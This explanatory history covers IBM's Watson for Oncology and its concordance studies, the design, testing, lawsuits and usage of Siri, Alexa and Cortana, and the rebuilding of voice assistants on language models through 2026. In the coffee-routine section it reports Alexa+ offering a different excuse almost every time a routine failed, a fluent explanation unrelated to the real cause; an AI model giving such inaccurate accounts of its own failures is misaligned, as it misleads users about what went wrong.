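Nearly all the published research on Watson for Oncology measured its concordance, or agreement, usually with the choice of a tumour board, a group of specialists who meet to discuss difficult cases. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* gathers the main results from India and Thailand, and *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* covers a study in Shanghai. The patient numbers for India and the figures for stomach cancer below come from *A meta-analysis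 of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021), which pooled nine studies.

| Country | Cancer | Patients | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| India | Breast | 638 | 93% |
| India | Lung, rectal and colon | 362 in all | 96%, 93% and 81% |
| China (Shanghai) | Colon and rectal | 250 | 91% |
| Thailand | Nine types | 590 | about 80% |
| South Korea and China | Stomach | 107 | 58% |
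| Denmark (unpublished) | Not given | Not given | about 33% |

The low figure for stomach cancer fits the complaint about American preferences, since Asian doctors often treat that disease differently.

High agreement rates usually include any doctor's choice that the program coloured green or orange. Seven of the pooled studies, with 1,738 patients in India, China and South Korea, reported the two colours separately.

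| Where Watson had put the doctors' choice | Patients | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Green (recommended) | 959 | 55.2% |
| Orange (for consideration) | 503 | 28.9% |
| Red (not recommended) | 166 | 9.6% |
| Not among its options | 110 | 6.3% |

Counting only green, Watson agreed with the doctors in 55% of cases. Counting orange as well raises the rate to 84% for the same cases. (Zhou and colleagues report an overall rate of 81.5% for green and orange combined, but their counts for early and advanced cancer add up to 84.2%.) Their totals also imply that two South Korean studies of colorectal cancer, with 725 patients between them, found a green match in only about 47% of cases.

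There is a good argument for including orange, because several treatments are often reasonable, and MYCIN's judges also accepted reasonable alternatives to their own choice. But including it makes the test much easier to pass. If the program lists one green, three orange and two red treatments for a patient, a random pick would match green 17% of the time and green or orange 67%. A concordance rate means little unless the reader knows how many options the program coloured orange.

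MYCIN's evaluation was also stricter because its judges did not know which advice came from a computer. Seven of the nine studies that Zhou and colleagues pooled either had no such blinding or had no description of how it was done. If doctors see the program's answer before giving their own, they may agree with it partly because they have seen it. *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence* reviews similar programs, including OncoDoc2, for which agreement rose from 73% to 93% once the doctors were using it in their meetings.

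The same review describes a lung cancer program that applied rules based on guidelines, much like an expert system. Its recommendations matched doctors' recorded treatments 57% of the time, or 79% counting partial matches. The patients and scoring differed, so the figures are not directly comparable, but Watson's 55% and 84% do not look like a major advance over rule-based software.

Most of the researchers also had some stake in the product. STAT found in 2017 that all but one of the studies done by then came from a paying customer, had IBM staff among the authors, or both. *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer* (Kim, Woo and colleagues, 2019) and *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2019) both covered patients at Gachon University Gil Medical Center, a hospital with its own "Watson center".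 IBM employees worked on *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021), as did Edward Shortliffe, who had designed MYCIN more than forty years earlier.

### Why agreement is not benefit

When Watson and the doctors choose the same treatment, Watson doesn't change what the patient gets. If they agree on 840 of 1,000 patients, Watson can improve treatment only for the other 160, and only when its advice is better and the doctors follow it. If the doctors always follow its advice, and that advice is better in half of those cases and worse in the other half, the gains and losses roughly cancel out. Concordance studies don't measure whose choice was right in those 160 cases.

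Watson might still save time. S. P. Somashekhar of Manipal Hospitals in India told STAT that Watson took seconds to reach the answer that 20 doctors reached after a week of study and an hour's discussion. He said that for every case his tumour board discussed, there were five it had no time for. If Watson did as well on those cases as on the ones the board discussed, this was a real benefit. But researchers could also measure the time saved directly, along with survival and side effects.

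IBM chose not to run clinical trials before selling the product, and regulators in the United States and South Korea did not require any. Andrew Norden, IBM's deputy chief health officer until August 2017, dismissed the idea by asking whether anyone had ever run a randomised trial of parachutes. The benefit of a parachute is obvious without a trial, but the treatments Watson coloured green and orange might differ in survival by only a few percentage points, which a doctor could not detect without one. Yoon Sup Choi, a South Korean investor who has written a book on AI in health care, suggested that IBM had a commercial reason to avoid trials. Hospitals were already buying the product, so a trial could do little for sales, while a disappointing result could do a lot of damage.

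### The documents of 2018

IBM answered STAT's first investigation with a fact sheet on 5 September 2017, the day the investigation appeared. In it, IBM concluded that there was "no question" that the company was having a positive impact on cancer care, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM publishes ‘Get the Facts’ webpage after STAT investigation*. IBM cited more than 50 hospitals, 14,000 patients, the concordance studies, and testimonials from doctors and patients.

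Documents that STAT obtained the following year show that IBM staff already knew of customers' complaints, which Norden had listed in slides presented to colleagues in June and July 2017. A doctor at Jupiter had called the product worthless, in cruder language, and said that the hospital had bought it for marketing and could not use it for most cases. According to the slides, the number of training cases was small and "determined without statistical input", and IBM had designed studies to produce favourable results.

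In the most alarming example, Watson recommended a treatment for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. The treatment carries the strongest type of US drug warning against use in patients with serious bleeding. An expert system with one rule about bleeding would have rejected that treatment.

Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that it believed such recommendations came from IBM's testing of the system and had not gone to patients. Testing is meant to find dangerous errors, and many people who repeat the story leave out this context. Healthcare Dive notes that STAT reported no deaths from inaccurate advice. However, the reply does not address the complaint from Jupiter, which was a paying customer. IBM said it had learned from customers and had released 11 updates in the past year, including national treatment guidelines for several cancers.

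A few weeks later The Wall Street Journal published its own critical article, and John Kelly, a senior vice-president at IBM, responded in Healthcare Innovation's *IBM pushes back on negative Watson Health stories*. He said that, in research and feedback, the answer to whether Watson helped oncologists make better decisions had repeatedly been "a resounding 'yes'". His best evidence concerned Watson for Genomics, a separate product that analyses tumours' DNA. In one study it had found new mutations that doctors could act on in 32% of patients.

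Kelly also gave figures of 230 hospitals and 84,000 patients for IBM's three cancer products combined. Several news reports that summer attributed these totals to Watson for Oncology alone. The combined figures do not show how fast Watson for Oncology had grown since the 2017 fact sheet.

### The sale

Watson's health business was already shrinking. In June 2018 IBM cut back the part that helped hospitals manage contracts tied to the quality of their care, blaming soft demand and changes in American health law, and laid off an undisclosed number of staff. In January 2019, after a change of leadership in the division, Rometty told STAT that Watson for Oncology was "doing very well", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM CEO*.

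Three years later IBM agreed to sell the division's data and software to the investment firm Francisco Partners. The companies did not disclose the price, which Bloomberg put at more than $1 billion. IBM had spent about $3.6 billion on just two of the firms it bought to build the business, Truven and the medical-imaging company Merge Healthcare. It presumably earned something from them in the meantime, but still took a large loss.

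The announcement listed insurance-claims data, a drug reference service, imaging software and programs for managing clinical trials and government benefits, but not Watson for Oncology. Buyers evidently still wanted the databases and conventional software. The new owner named the business Merative, brought back Merge and Truven as product names, and left the Watson name, which IBM had advertised for a decade, out of its pitch.

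Dark Daily, a newsletter for medical laboratories, quotes The Wall Street Journal as saying that reality had "fallen short" of the promise. It also quotes Bob Kocher, a health-care investor, who thought that AI products that really improved care for many patients were still many years away. This was a common conclusion in 2021 and 2022, but it was based on Watson, whose recommendations people had entered by hand.

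### Was Watson judged too harshly?

In *The Shaming of Watson*, Joel Selanikio charted the growing number of online articles that mentioned Watson's health business together with the word "fail", and he called some of STAT's criticisms "frankly silly". For example, he did not see why the public should be expected to understand a database for cancer specialists. He has a point about the public, but IBM had advertised the product on television, and STAT had also found that hospital executives misunderstood it.

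MIT Technology Review made a stronger defence in 2017, arguing that most of the criticism was a reaction to IBM's optimistic claims about how far along Watson would be and did not identify any particular flaw in the technology. It also argued that every company that wanted to use machine learning in medicine faced the same shortage of well-organised data. This was fair to IBM's researchers, but it was written before the 2018 documents came to light. Those documents described particular flaws, above all in the training cases.

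Critics also tended to overlook the customers who liked Watson, which could be useful even when it gave doctors no new information. At Gil Medical Center in South Korea, five doctors met with the patient and viewed Watson's recommendations on a screen. Uhn Lee, who ran the programme, said that the survival rates on the screen allowed junior doctors to challenge their seniors, who would previously have had the last word. Patients took home a packet of treatment options and articles to read.

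The best case for Watson for Oncology came from Mongolia. UB Songdo Hospital in Ulaanbaatar had no cancer specialists, and its general doctors followed the program's suggestions nearly 100% of the time. For their patients, the opinion of a leading New York hospital was probably a great improvement on what they would otherwise have received, even if it sometimes favoured drugs that were hard to get. But these doctors were also the least able to notice a mistake like the one about the bleeding patient. Comparing how UB Songdo's patients fared before and after Watson arrived would have been more useful than another concordance study.

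## Siri, Alexa and other voice assistants, 2010–2022

Apple apparently set its 1987 film *Knowledge Navigator*, about a professor and his talking computer, in 2011. In October 2011, eight months after Watson's quiz match, Apple announced the iPhone 4S with a talking assistant called Siri. Within about three years, Microsoft had launched Cortana and Amazon had launched Alexa on its Echo speaker. Google's assistant was first called Google Now and later Google Assistant.

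Voice assistants were much easier to judge than a system that advises on cancer treatment. Someone who asks for a song knows within seconds whether the right one is playing.

### One request, step by step

Suppose someone in a kitchen says, "Alexa, will it rain in Leeds tomorrow?" An assistant of this period handled the request in six steps.

1. **Wake word.** The speaker's microphone is always on, but the device responds only to commands that follow one particular word, as Purao, Hao and Meng (2021) describe. On the Echo the word is "Alexa".
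2. **Speech recognition.** A program converts the sound into text.
3. **Choice of intent.** Another program assigns the text to one category on a fixed list of requests, such as "set a timer" or "give a weather forecast". Each category is called an intent.
4. **Details.** The program looks for the facts that this intent needs, here a place (Leeds) and a day (tomorrow). If the user names no place, it might assume the user's home town.
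5. **Service.** The assistant sends the place and day to a weather service, which returns a forecast.
6. **Reply.** The forecast goes into a prepared sentence, and a synthetic voice reads it out.

Errors compound across the steps of a request. If an assistant recognizes the speech, identifies the intent, fills in the details and chooses the service with 95% accuracy at each step, it gets about 81% of requests right (0.95⁴). Someone who makes 18 requests a day would see three or four failures. Perfect speech recognition would raise the success rate only to about 86%, because the other three steps would still be 95% accurate.

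Siri's early mistakes show these steps going wrong. The examples below come from a test described in Fortune's *Minneapolis street test* (2012) and from buyers' complaints in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *In re iPhone 4S Consumer Litigation* (2014). Apple did not publish the causes, so those in the first column are guesses based on Siri's replies.

| Step that probably failed | Request | Siri's response |
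| --- | --- | --- |
| Speech recognition | "How do you play an A chord?" | Offered a web search for "how do you plan a quart?" |
| Choice of intent | "How do you play a B minor chord?" | Looked for "B minor chord" in the owner's music |
| Details | "Where is Elvis buried?" | Took the person's name to be "Elvis Buried" |
| Details | "I want to go to Lake Superior" | Gave directions to a company called Lake Superior X-Ray |
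| Service | "How do I get from Boston to New York?" | Could give directions only from the user's current location |

A speech recognition error could also cause errors in later steps. When a tester asked about the next Halley's Comet, Siri transcribed the name as "Haley's comment", treated the request as a question about the calendar, and replied that there were no meetings matching "Haley's".

### Why each ability was separate work

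A voice assistant could do only what its developers had built it to do. To add bus times, for example, they would have to create a new intent, collect the many ways people ask ("when's the next 38?", "have I missed my bus?"), list the details needed, connect a source of live times, write the replies, and repeat most of this for each language. Their existing work on weather would help very little.

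New intents could also interfere with old ones, as new rules did in XCON. For example, "play" nearly always means music, but it becomes ambiguous if a developer adds an intent for guitar chords. Follow-up questions needed separate work because the assistant had to keep the earlier request and apply the new detail to it. One Siri user complained that when they asked about today's weather and then "what about tomorrow?", Siri offered to search the web for those words.

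Voice assistants usually fell back on web search when a request matched no intent. In June 2012 Siri got 60% of its answers from Google, including all its navigation. Apple then connected it to its own maps and to suppliers of sports scores, film times and restaurant bookings. By December 2013 Google search supplied only 4% of its answers, according to Elmer-DeWitt (2013), in *Apple’s Siri went to a C+ from C*. As the title suggests, the analyst who ran the tests thought these changes had improved Siri by half a grade in a year.

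### Siri before Apple

Siri co-founder Adam Cheyer built a forerunner in 1993. He imagined an assistant that would find and combine the right services from computers around the world. The company behind Siri grew out of the research institute SRI International. According to Big Technology's *Siri Co-Founder*, another co-founder, Norman Winarsky, dates the project to 2003, when the Pentagon's research agency DARPA began funding an assistant that would learn.

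Siri launched as a free, independent iPhone app in February 2010. Cheyer told the podcast Pioneers of AI that a user could ask it to book a four-star restaurant in Palo Alto for three people at 7 p.m., and then say "make it 8:00 PM". The founders called it a "do engine", in contrast to a search engine. They planned to earn a commission on each sale it completed, so a hotel would pay for a booking and not just for an advert (Weber, *Secrets of Siri*, Computer History Museum).

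Steve Jobs courted the founders himself, and Apple bought the company two months after the app appeared, for an estimated $200 million. Apple shut down the app, which Cheyer says was easier because it was free, and rebuilt Siri as an iPhone feature. The new version could send a text, set an alarm and move a meeting, which an outside app could not easily have done. But Apple did not adopt the commission model, and it built only part of the wider system of connected services. The original app could book restaurants in 2010, but Apple's version could not do so until the software release of autumn 2012.

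Winarsky thought the more important change was in scope. He told Purtill, in *A Siri creator is surprised by how much Siri still can't do*, that the founders had planned to start with travel and entertainment. If an airline cancelled your flight, Siri would already be looking for another route or a hotel room by the time you took out your phone. It would learn these areas "flawlessly" and then expand to related ones. Apple instead launched it as an assistant for every part of life. R1's builders had succeeded partly because they chose a narrow task with a finite parts list, and Winarsky's plan also had the advantage of a narrow scope.

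The founders have disagreed about how well Apple's version worked. Dag Kittlaus, Siri's first chief executive, defended it in June 2012, after leaving Apple. Fortune reported that he told an audience in Chicago that nobody launches such a product unless it is "into the 90th percentile of working if you're using it properly". By 2018 Winarsky was saying that Siri had fallen short of his predictions, though he blamed this partly on how hard it is to forecast technology. Cheyer has more recently argued that the original Siri was "more agentic", meaning better at carrying out tasks, than anything available now. This is too generous, since the app could run only a short list of errands, while current AI agents can operate software nobody prepared for them.

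Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak also thought Siri had been more accurate before Apple bought it, according to Gizmodo's *1600 Question Test Shows How Bad Siri Really Is*. This is hard to check because nobody seems to have tested the original app the way analysts later tested Apple's version. A program that handles fewer kinds of request can seem more accurate because people ask it for less.

### What Apple's advertisements showed

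At the launch, Apple's presenter asked Siri for the weather, the time in Paris, a Greek restaurant in Palo Alto and a definition of mitosis, among other things, and got a good answer every time. He also called Siri a "beta", or unfinished version, and said people could not ask it everything. Apple's later marketing was bolder. Its website claimed that Siri "understands what you say and knows what you mean", and a senior vice-president said the breakthrough was "the ability to understand what you mean and act on it". The *Amended Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2013), which some buyers filed against Apple, collects these statements.

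Seven of the ten television commercials for the iPhone 4S were only about Siri. In one, called "Rock God", a young guitarist asks Siri how to play "London Calling" and a B minor ninth chord, gets the notes at once, and has it text two friends about a concert. Each advert closed with the words "sequences shortened", a disclaimer that covered Siri's speed but not the chance that it would get a request wrong.

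A HuffPost reporter read every line of Apple's Siri advert "Rock God" to an iPhone, with one attempt at each. Siri responded as it had in the advert to two of the seven lines, one of them after a long delay. The reporter was a single tester with a self-described Southern drawl, using one network, and one of the mistakes was only "are" for "our" in a text message. It was still a fair test of the advert, because Apple had chosen the lines.

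Gene Munster, an analyst at the investment bank Piper Jaffray, tested Siri in June 2012. His team asked it 800 questions in a quiet room and 800 on the streets of Minneapolis.

| | Understood the question | Answered it correctly | Correct answers among those understood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quiet room | 89% | 68% | 76% |
| Street | 83% | 62% | 75% |

Street noise made Siri worse at recognizing words but did not affect the later steps, which failed on about a quarter of the questions Siri had heard correctly. Google's search engine answered 86% of the questions correctly, though the testers typed them. Kittlaus's "90th percentile" was therefore roughly accurate for recognizing words in a quiet room, but not for answering questions.

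Munster repeated the quiet-room test in December, and Siri scored 77%. Fortune's *In Piper Jaffray re-test, Siri raises her grade* (2012) reported that he had also raised the June score from 68% to 76% without explanation. Siri had therefore improved by either nine points or one, depending on which June score was correct.

### The lawsuit

In March 2012 a New York iPhone owner, Frank Fazio, sued Apple for false advertising, and three other buyers joined the case. Each had paid $199 or $299 for an iPhone 4S, when the previous model started at $99. One could not get Siri to give the weather in Palm Springs or the date of St Patrick's Day, the sort of request the adverts had shown. Others asked for more than the adverts suggested Siri could do. Fazio, for example, wanted to know which of two McDonald's sandwiches contained more fat. Apple replied that it had openly labelled Siri a beta that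 would keep improving, according to Law360's *Fazio v. Apple, Inc*.

The buyers who sued over Siri complained that it did not work "on a consistent basis". Judge Claudia Wilken asked them whether that meant 90% was good enough, or 50%. They would not name a figure, and in February 2014 she dismissed the case for good. She ruled that phrases such as "amazing assistant" were "mere puffery", too vague to be false. She also thought that reasonable customers know commercials are unlikely to show failed attempts.

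The Ninth Circuit voted two to one to uphold the dismissal of a class action over Apple's Siri advertising in *In re iPhone 4S Consumer Litigation* (2016). The dissenting judge, Barry Silverman, called Apple's main argument "baloney". He wrote that no refrigerator advert promises that the refrigerator will keep food cold consistently, but anyone would take that to be implied, especially if the advert shows it doing so. That May, the court declined to reconsider the case, according to Top Class Actions' *Apple Gets Siri False Advertising Class Action Lawsuit Dismissed*.

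Apple won because the judges found the complaint too vague to go to trial. Nobody tested Siri in court, so the outcome is not evidence that the adverts were accurate. Silverman seems right that a demonstration implies the product usually works, although buyers in 2011 had more reason to expect mistakes from speech software than from refrigerators. Under this ruling, showing Siri answer a question was both more appealing and less legally risky than claiming that it answered 68% of them.

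Apple still sold four million iPhone 4S handsets in the first three days, a record for an iPhone at the time, according to The Information. That figure doesn't show how many people bought the phone for Siri, and many would have bought any new iPhone.

### How Alexa and Cortana compared

Each year from 2017, the investment firm Loup Ventures tested the main assistants with 800 questions and commands covering local places, shopping, navigation, general information and control of the device. The Loop's *Annual smart speaker IQ test* (2018) gives the results for speakers, and VentureBeat (2019) gives the results for phones.

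| Correct answers | Google Assistant | Siri | Alexa | Cortana |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speakers, the year before | 81% | 52% | 64% | 56% |
| Phones, 2018 | 85.5% | 78.5% | 61.4% | 52.4% |
| Speakers, December 2018 | 88% | 75% | 73% | 63% |
| Phones, 2019 | 92.9% | 83.1% | 79.8% | Not tested |

Speech recognition had improved so much since 2012 that by 2019 all three remaining assistants understood at least 99.8% of the questions, and almost every wrong answer came from a later step. Siri scored low on speakers in early 2018, just as Apple launched the HomePod, a $349 speaker whose reviewers called its Siri functions "dopey" and "embarrassingly inadequate". Siri did far better on phones that year, so the shared name could mislead buyers who knew Siri from a phone, much as the name "Watson" misled hospitals.

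Although Amazon is a retailer, Alexa answered only 71% of shopping questions correctly in 2019, compared with 92% for Google. It came last on local questions, navigation and commands. Its best category was general information, at 93%.

In 2016 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, claimed in a speech about Cortana that "bots are the new apps". Cortana came last in Loup's 2018 test of assistants on phones, answering barely half the questions correctly. Loup dropped it from the test the next year because Microsoft was moving away from consumers (Voicebot's *Google Again Leads in Voice Assistant IQ Test*). Microsoft withdrew Cortana's phone app in 2021.

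In February 2023 Nadella said that Cortana, Alexa, Google Assistant and Siri "were all dumb as a rock" (Bove, 2023). He had a new AI product to promote, and disparaging the old ones helped him do that. Google Assistant had been answering 93% of Loup's questions correctly, but those questions were short and had definite answers. Nadella's broader complaint, that Cortana had failed to become the "new front-end" through which people got their information, was certainly correct.

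### What regular users expected and what they did

Ewa Luger and Abigail Sellen of Microsoft Research interviewed 14 regular users, most of them in Britain, between November 2014 and February 2015. Ten used Siri, five Google Now and one Cortana (two people used both Siri and Google Now). *Like Having a Really Bad PA* takes its title from one woman's description of Siri. The sample is too small to show how common any experience was. But everyone in it had chosen to use an assistant for at least a month, so none of the complaints came from people who had given up quickly.

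None of the assistants met the group's initial expectations. Most people asked for simple things, mainly the weather and reminders, and only one person preferred an assistant to other ways of doing a task. People in the group learned to drop words, speak slowly and stick to keywords, although Apple had told customers they could "just talk the way you talk".

Users quickly lost trust in voice assistants. They usually gave up on a task after two to six failures, and then rarely tried anything harder. Several would never let an assistant place a phone call, for fear of ringing somebody they had not spoken to in years. Half did not know what their assistant could do, and neither the screen nor the voice made this clear. People who knew less about technology had started with higher hopes and were more likely to blame themselves when a request failed.

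Nearly everyone Luger and Sellen interviewed had started by playing with their assistant. Developers had written funny replies to particular phrases, and people enjoyed finding them. One woman whose requests kept failing noted with surprise that Siri had "nailed the jokes". A prepared joke is the easiest thing for an assistant to get right, since it needs no details from the user and no outside service. But a witty reply looks like a sign of intelligence to a new owner, and some interviewees became less forgiving when useful requests then failed.

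Whole households used smart speakers together. Horizon CDT's *Examining Amazon Echo Use in the Home* (2018), based on recordings from people's homes, found that families repeatedly retried failed requests and discussed what had gone wrong, which was not always obvious.

### A few requests, over and over

Smart speakers kept logs, so researchers could study their use without relying on people's memories in interviews. Tawfiq Ammari of the University of Michigan, with researchers at Mozilla and Yahoo, collected logs of about 259,000 requests from 170 households. Mozilla published a summary of the study.

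| | Amazon Alexa | Google Home |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Households | 82 | 88 |
| Requests | 193,665 | 65,499 |
| Average requests on a day with any use | 18.2 | 23.2 |
| Controlling lights and other devices | about 17% | about 10% |
| Not understood, or other talk mistaken for a request | 11% | 17% |

Music, searches and control of household devices were the most common uses on both. The two error rates are not comparable because the companies logged errors differently. Both rates also leave out requests that the speaker interpreted correctly but answered badly. One man was annoyed that his kitchen speaker would not "turn the light off" unless he said "the kitchen light". A person standing in that kitchen would have known which light he meant, but the speaker required him to name it.

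Averages overstate how much a typical household used these devices, because a few households used them constantly. The median Google Home household made 10 requests on the days it used the speaker. *Externalised Domestication*, by Brause and Blank, reports that Frank Bentley and colleagues found a median of 4.1 requests a day, with music making up 40% of requests and information 17%. This lower figure probably includes days when the speaker went unused. The two studies are not independent, because Bentley's paper, *Understanding the Long-Term Use*, appears to have analysed the same 88 Google homes.

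In 2015 Apple announced that Siri was receiving a billion requests a week (Silbert, 2015, *Why voice assistants like Siri still aren't cutting it*). Spread over, say, 400 million devices, that would be two or three requests each per week. Silbert also quotes an analyst who said that assistants "get more wrong than right". That was too harsh, since Siri was right about two-thirds of the time in Munster's tests even in 2012.

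### Medical questions

People also asked voice assistants about their health, where a wrong answer could do harm that a wrong song could not. Miner, Milstein and colleagues (2016), in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, tested how four phone assistants, including Siri and Cortana, responded to statements about health and violence. When told "I want to commit suicide", Siri gave the number of a helpline. When told "I was raped", it did not recognise the statement, and only Cortana referred the speaker to a sexual assault hotline. The difference suggests that Siri relied on responses written for particular statements rather than a general understanding of speech, and that nobody at Apple had thought to write one for the second statement.

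Bickmore, Trinh and colleagues tested Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant with 54 members of the public in *Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information* (2018). Participants read written medical scenarios, such as one about combining medicines, asked an assistant about them in their own words, and said what they would do. They got an answer in only 168 of 394 attempts (43%). In 49 of those 168, the action they chose could have harmed a patient, and in 27 it could have killed one.

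The study used deliberately difficult cases, so its results don't show the risk to an ordinary user, and nobody was hurt. The failures often came from the length of the question. Participants had to describe the patient, the medicine and the symptom, but the assistants were built to pick one intent and a few details from a short sentence. They would catch one part and drop the rest, and participants then acted on a correct answer to a different question.

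### Alexa's skills and Amazon's losses

In 2015 Amazon began letting outside developers write skills for Alexa, so that it would not have to build every ability by hand. Each skill was an add-on that gave Alexa one more ability, such as ordering a pizza or playing a quiz. Amazon promoted the growing number of skills, and by 2019 it counted more than 100,000.

Few skills gained regular users. VoiceLabs, which measured the use of voice apps, reported in early 2017 that 69% of Alexa's skills had no more than one customer review. Only about 3% of people who tried a skill were still using it in the second week. Unlike a phone, a speaker has no screen of icons to remind its owner what is installed, so people had to remember that a skill existed, what it was called, and often a set phrase for opening it. Even before there were skills, the users Luger and Sellen studied had trouble remembering what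 their assistants could do.

Amazon sold the speakers at around cost and hoped to profit when people used them, above all for shopping. Bove reports that Alexa and Echo jobs at Amazon rose from about 1,000 to 5,000 between 2016 and 2017, and that the company had reportedly sold 100 million Alexa devices by 2019. As an illustration, if each of those 5,000 employees cost $200,000 a year, the staff alone would cost $1 billion a year, or $10 per device. At an assumed profit of 5% on each sale, covering that would take $200 a year per device in purchases that owners would not have made otherwise.

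Few people shopped by voice. In a survey of device owners reported in MediaPost's *Top Use of Amazon Alexa, Google Home*, ordering products ranked last of ten common uses. *The Reality Behind Voice Shopping Hype* (Anand, 2018) reported that only about 2% of people with Alexa devices had bought anything by voice that year, and that most of them had done so only once. Amazon disputed this, saying that millions of customers shopped with Alexa. Both claims could be true, since 2% of 50 million people is a million. Voice shopping was probably unpopular because people want to see what they are buying and compare prices, which is harder when a voice reads out the options than when they are listed on a page.

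Business Insider reported in November 2022 that Amazon's devices division was on course to lose about $10 billion that year. The Wall Street Journal later put the division's losses from 2017 to 2021 at more than $25 billion. Both figures include products other than Alexa, such as Kindle e-readers, and Amazon's managers had long credited the devices with some of the money their owners spent elsewhere on the site. But no reasonable share of that spending would make up for losses that large. Alexa was one of the main targets when Amazon began cutting 18,000 jobs in January 2023.

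### Timers, music and lights

Owners had less reason for regret than Amazon did. *Smart Speaker Owners Agree That Questions, Music and Weather Are Killer Apps* (2019), Voicebot's report on an American survey, found that about two-thirds of owners asked questions and played streamed music at least monthly, and nearly 40% did so daily. Voicebot covers the voice industry and wrote the report with a company that sells voice software, so it had an incentive to report favorable results. But logs from the Alexa study also show sustained use. Households kept making requests over an average of 210 days, long after the novelty should have worn off.

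Voice assistants suited jobs that need one command and one or two details, where a mistake is obvious and easy to fix. They also helped when people's hands were busy, and the people Luger and Sellen studied used them while cycling, driving and looking after children. One man estimated that setting a reminder by hand on an iPhone took four to seven steps before any typing, but he could do it by voice in one sentence. Speaking can save time even at 80% accuracy. If a spoken request takes 5 seconds and the manual way takes 20, speaking first and doing it by hand after a failure takes 9 seconds on average.

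Andy, who advised clients with physical and mental health problems on technology, was probably the most satisfied person in the study. He had bought an iPhone for Siri and was "so excited" to find that his clients could use Siri too. He explored what it could do from the start and tolerated more mistakes than most people did. He liked that it read his messages aloud in the car and offered to send a reply, which he compared to talking with a co-driver.

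## Voice assistants rebuilt on language models, 2023–2026

By 2022, voice assistants handled timers and music reliably but did poorly at most tasks that took more than one sentence. That November, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which let anyone hold a long conversation with a computer for free. Amazon, Apple and Google then began using language models to replace the part of their assistants that sorted requests into intents. Amazon and Apple took much longer than their first demonstrations had suggested, and Apple agreed to compensate customers for the delay.

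### What the language model replaces

The speaker still listens for a wake word, turns speech into text and reads out a reply. In between, a language model receives the text of the request, the conversation so far, and a list of tools, which are functions described in words that the model can call. A tool for switching devices, for example, might need a device's name and either "on" or "off". The model writes an answer or a tool call. If it writes a tool call, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, which the model turns into a sentence.

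Developers no longer have to collect every way a user might ask about a bus. Follow-up questions also need much less special work, because the model receives the earlier conversation. In 2012 Siri could not connect "what about tomorrow?" to a question about the weather. In Techlicious' *Is the new Siri really better?*, a reviewer asked a test version of Apple's new Siri to turn on a 7:30 alarm, then asked what other alarms were set around that time. Siri listed ones at 7:33 and 7:36, and turned them on when the reviewer said to turn "those" on as well.

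A drawback of language models is that they don't always produce the exact commands that devices need. If the owner has registered a light as "Hallway Lamp 2" and the model writes "hall light", the software that controls the light may reject the command. Language models also usually choose their words with a little randomness, so the same request can produce different output at different times. This makes conversation less repetitive, but it is undesirable when controlling a device. The old assistants were bad at unexpected phrasing, but they treated a familiar phrase the same way every time.

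Even a small error rate is noticeable at home. In a household that makes 18 requests a day, an assistant that gets 98% of them right makes a mistake about once every three days. A bedtime command that requires the model to write five device commands, each with a 98% chance of being right, fails about one night in ten (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90).

### A coffee routine that stopped working

In *How AI broke the smart home in 2025*, Jennifer Pattison Tuohy, who reviews smart-home products for The Verge, described a routine that made her Bosch coffee machine brew a coffee when she asked Alexa. After she upgraded to Alexa+, Amazon's new version of Alexa, which is built on language models, the routine no longer ran reliably, and Alexa+ gave a different excuse almost every time.

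Under the old design, a routine was a stored phrase that ran a stored command, so the assistant had little to interpret. A language model has to recognise that the sentence refers to a routine, choose the tool that runs routines (and not, say, the one that controls the coffee machine directly), and supply the right name. It can go wrong at any of these steps, and it can also write a fluent explanation unrelated to the real cause. Amazon did not publish a diagnosis, but the changing explanations point to the model more than to the coffee machine, because a broken connection would probably have failed the same way each morning.

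Engineers can reduce these errors by restricting the model's output to commands that exist, or by sending familiar phrases to the older command system and using the model only for the rest. But a program still has to decide which requests are familiar, and "make me a coffee" can be a command or the start of a conversation.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested 13 language models in *HomeBench* on smart-home instructions, some of them impossible, such as a request to change a device the home did not have. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got none of the instructions completely right when they covered several devices and included impossible requests. Current models are far stronger, so the result is weak evidence of what a new assistant could do today, but it helps explain why companies with impressive chatbots in 2024 could not simply connect them to people's houses.

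### Apple's demonstration and the advertisements

Apple showed its new Siri at its developer conference on 10 June 2024, as part of Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features. MacRumors' *Siri Lawsuit* (2026) lists three new abilities: understanding the user's personal context, awareness of what was on the screen, and more control within apps. In the demonstration, an iPhone user asked about their mother's flight and their lunch plans, and Siri found the details in Mail and Messages.

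This was much harder than reporting the weather because Siri had to find the right email, look up the flight, find the message about lunch and work out which restaurant it meant.

The iPhone 16 went on sale that September, and Apple advertised it with the new Siri. In a commercial called "More Personal Siri", the actor Bella Ramsey spots an acquaintance at an event and asks Siri for the name of the man from a meeting a couple of months earlier, which Siri supplies. Ramsey's commercials showed features that customers could not use, according to Tom's Guide's *Apple agrees $250m settlement over Siri class action lawsuit*.

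Customers got a smaller update that autumn, with a new look that was easy to mistake for the new abilities. Tom's Guide's *I just tested new Siri vs Old Siri* describes a glowing animation, the option to type requests, and a Siri that kept listening so a conversation could continue.

On 7 March 2025 Apple announced that the personal features would take longer than it had thought and that it expected to release them "in the coming year". It then withdrew the advertisements, which had run for several months (Tsai, 2026, *Delayed Siri Features Settlement*).

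### Was the demonstration real?

In April 2025 The Information reported that the June demonstration had surprised members of the Siri team because they had never seen working versions of the features. According to the report, the only part of the demonstration running on their test devices was the coloured ribbon of light around the edge of the screen.

Two months later Craig Federighi, who runs Apple's software engineering, and Greg Joswiak, its marketing chief, denied to The Wall Street Journal that the demonstration had been fake. Federighi said Apple had filmed working software with a real language model, and had held the features back because they were not reliable enough.

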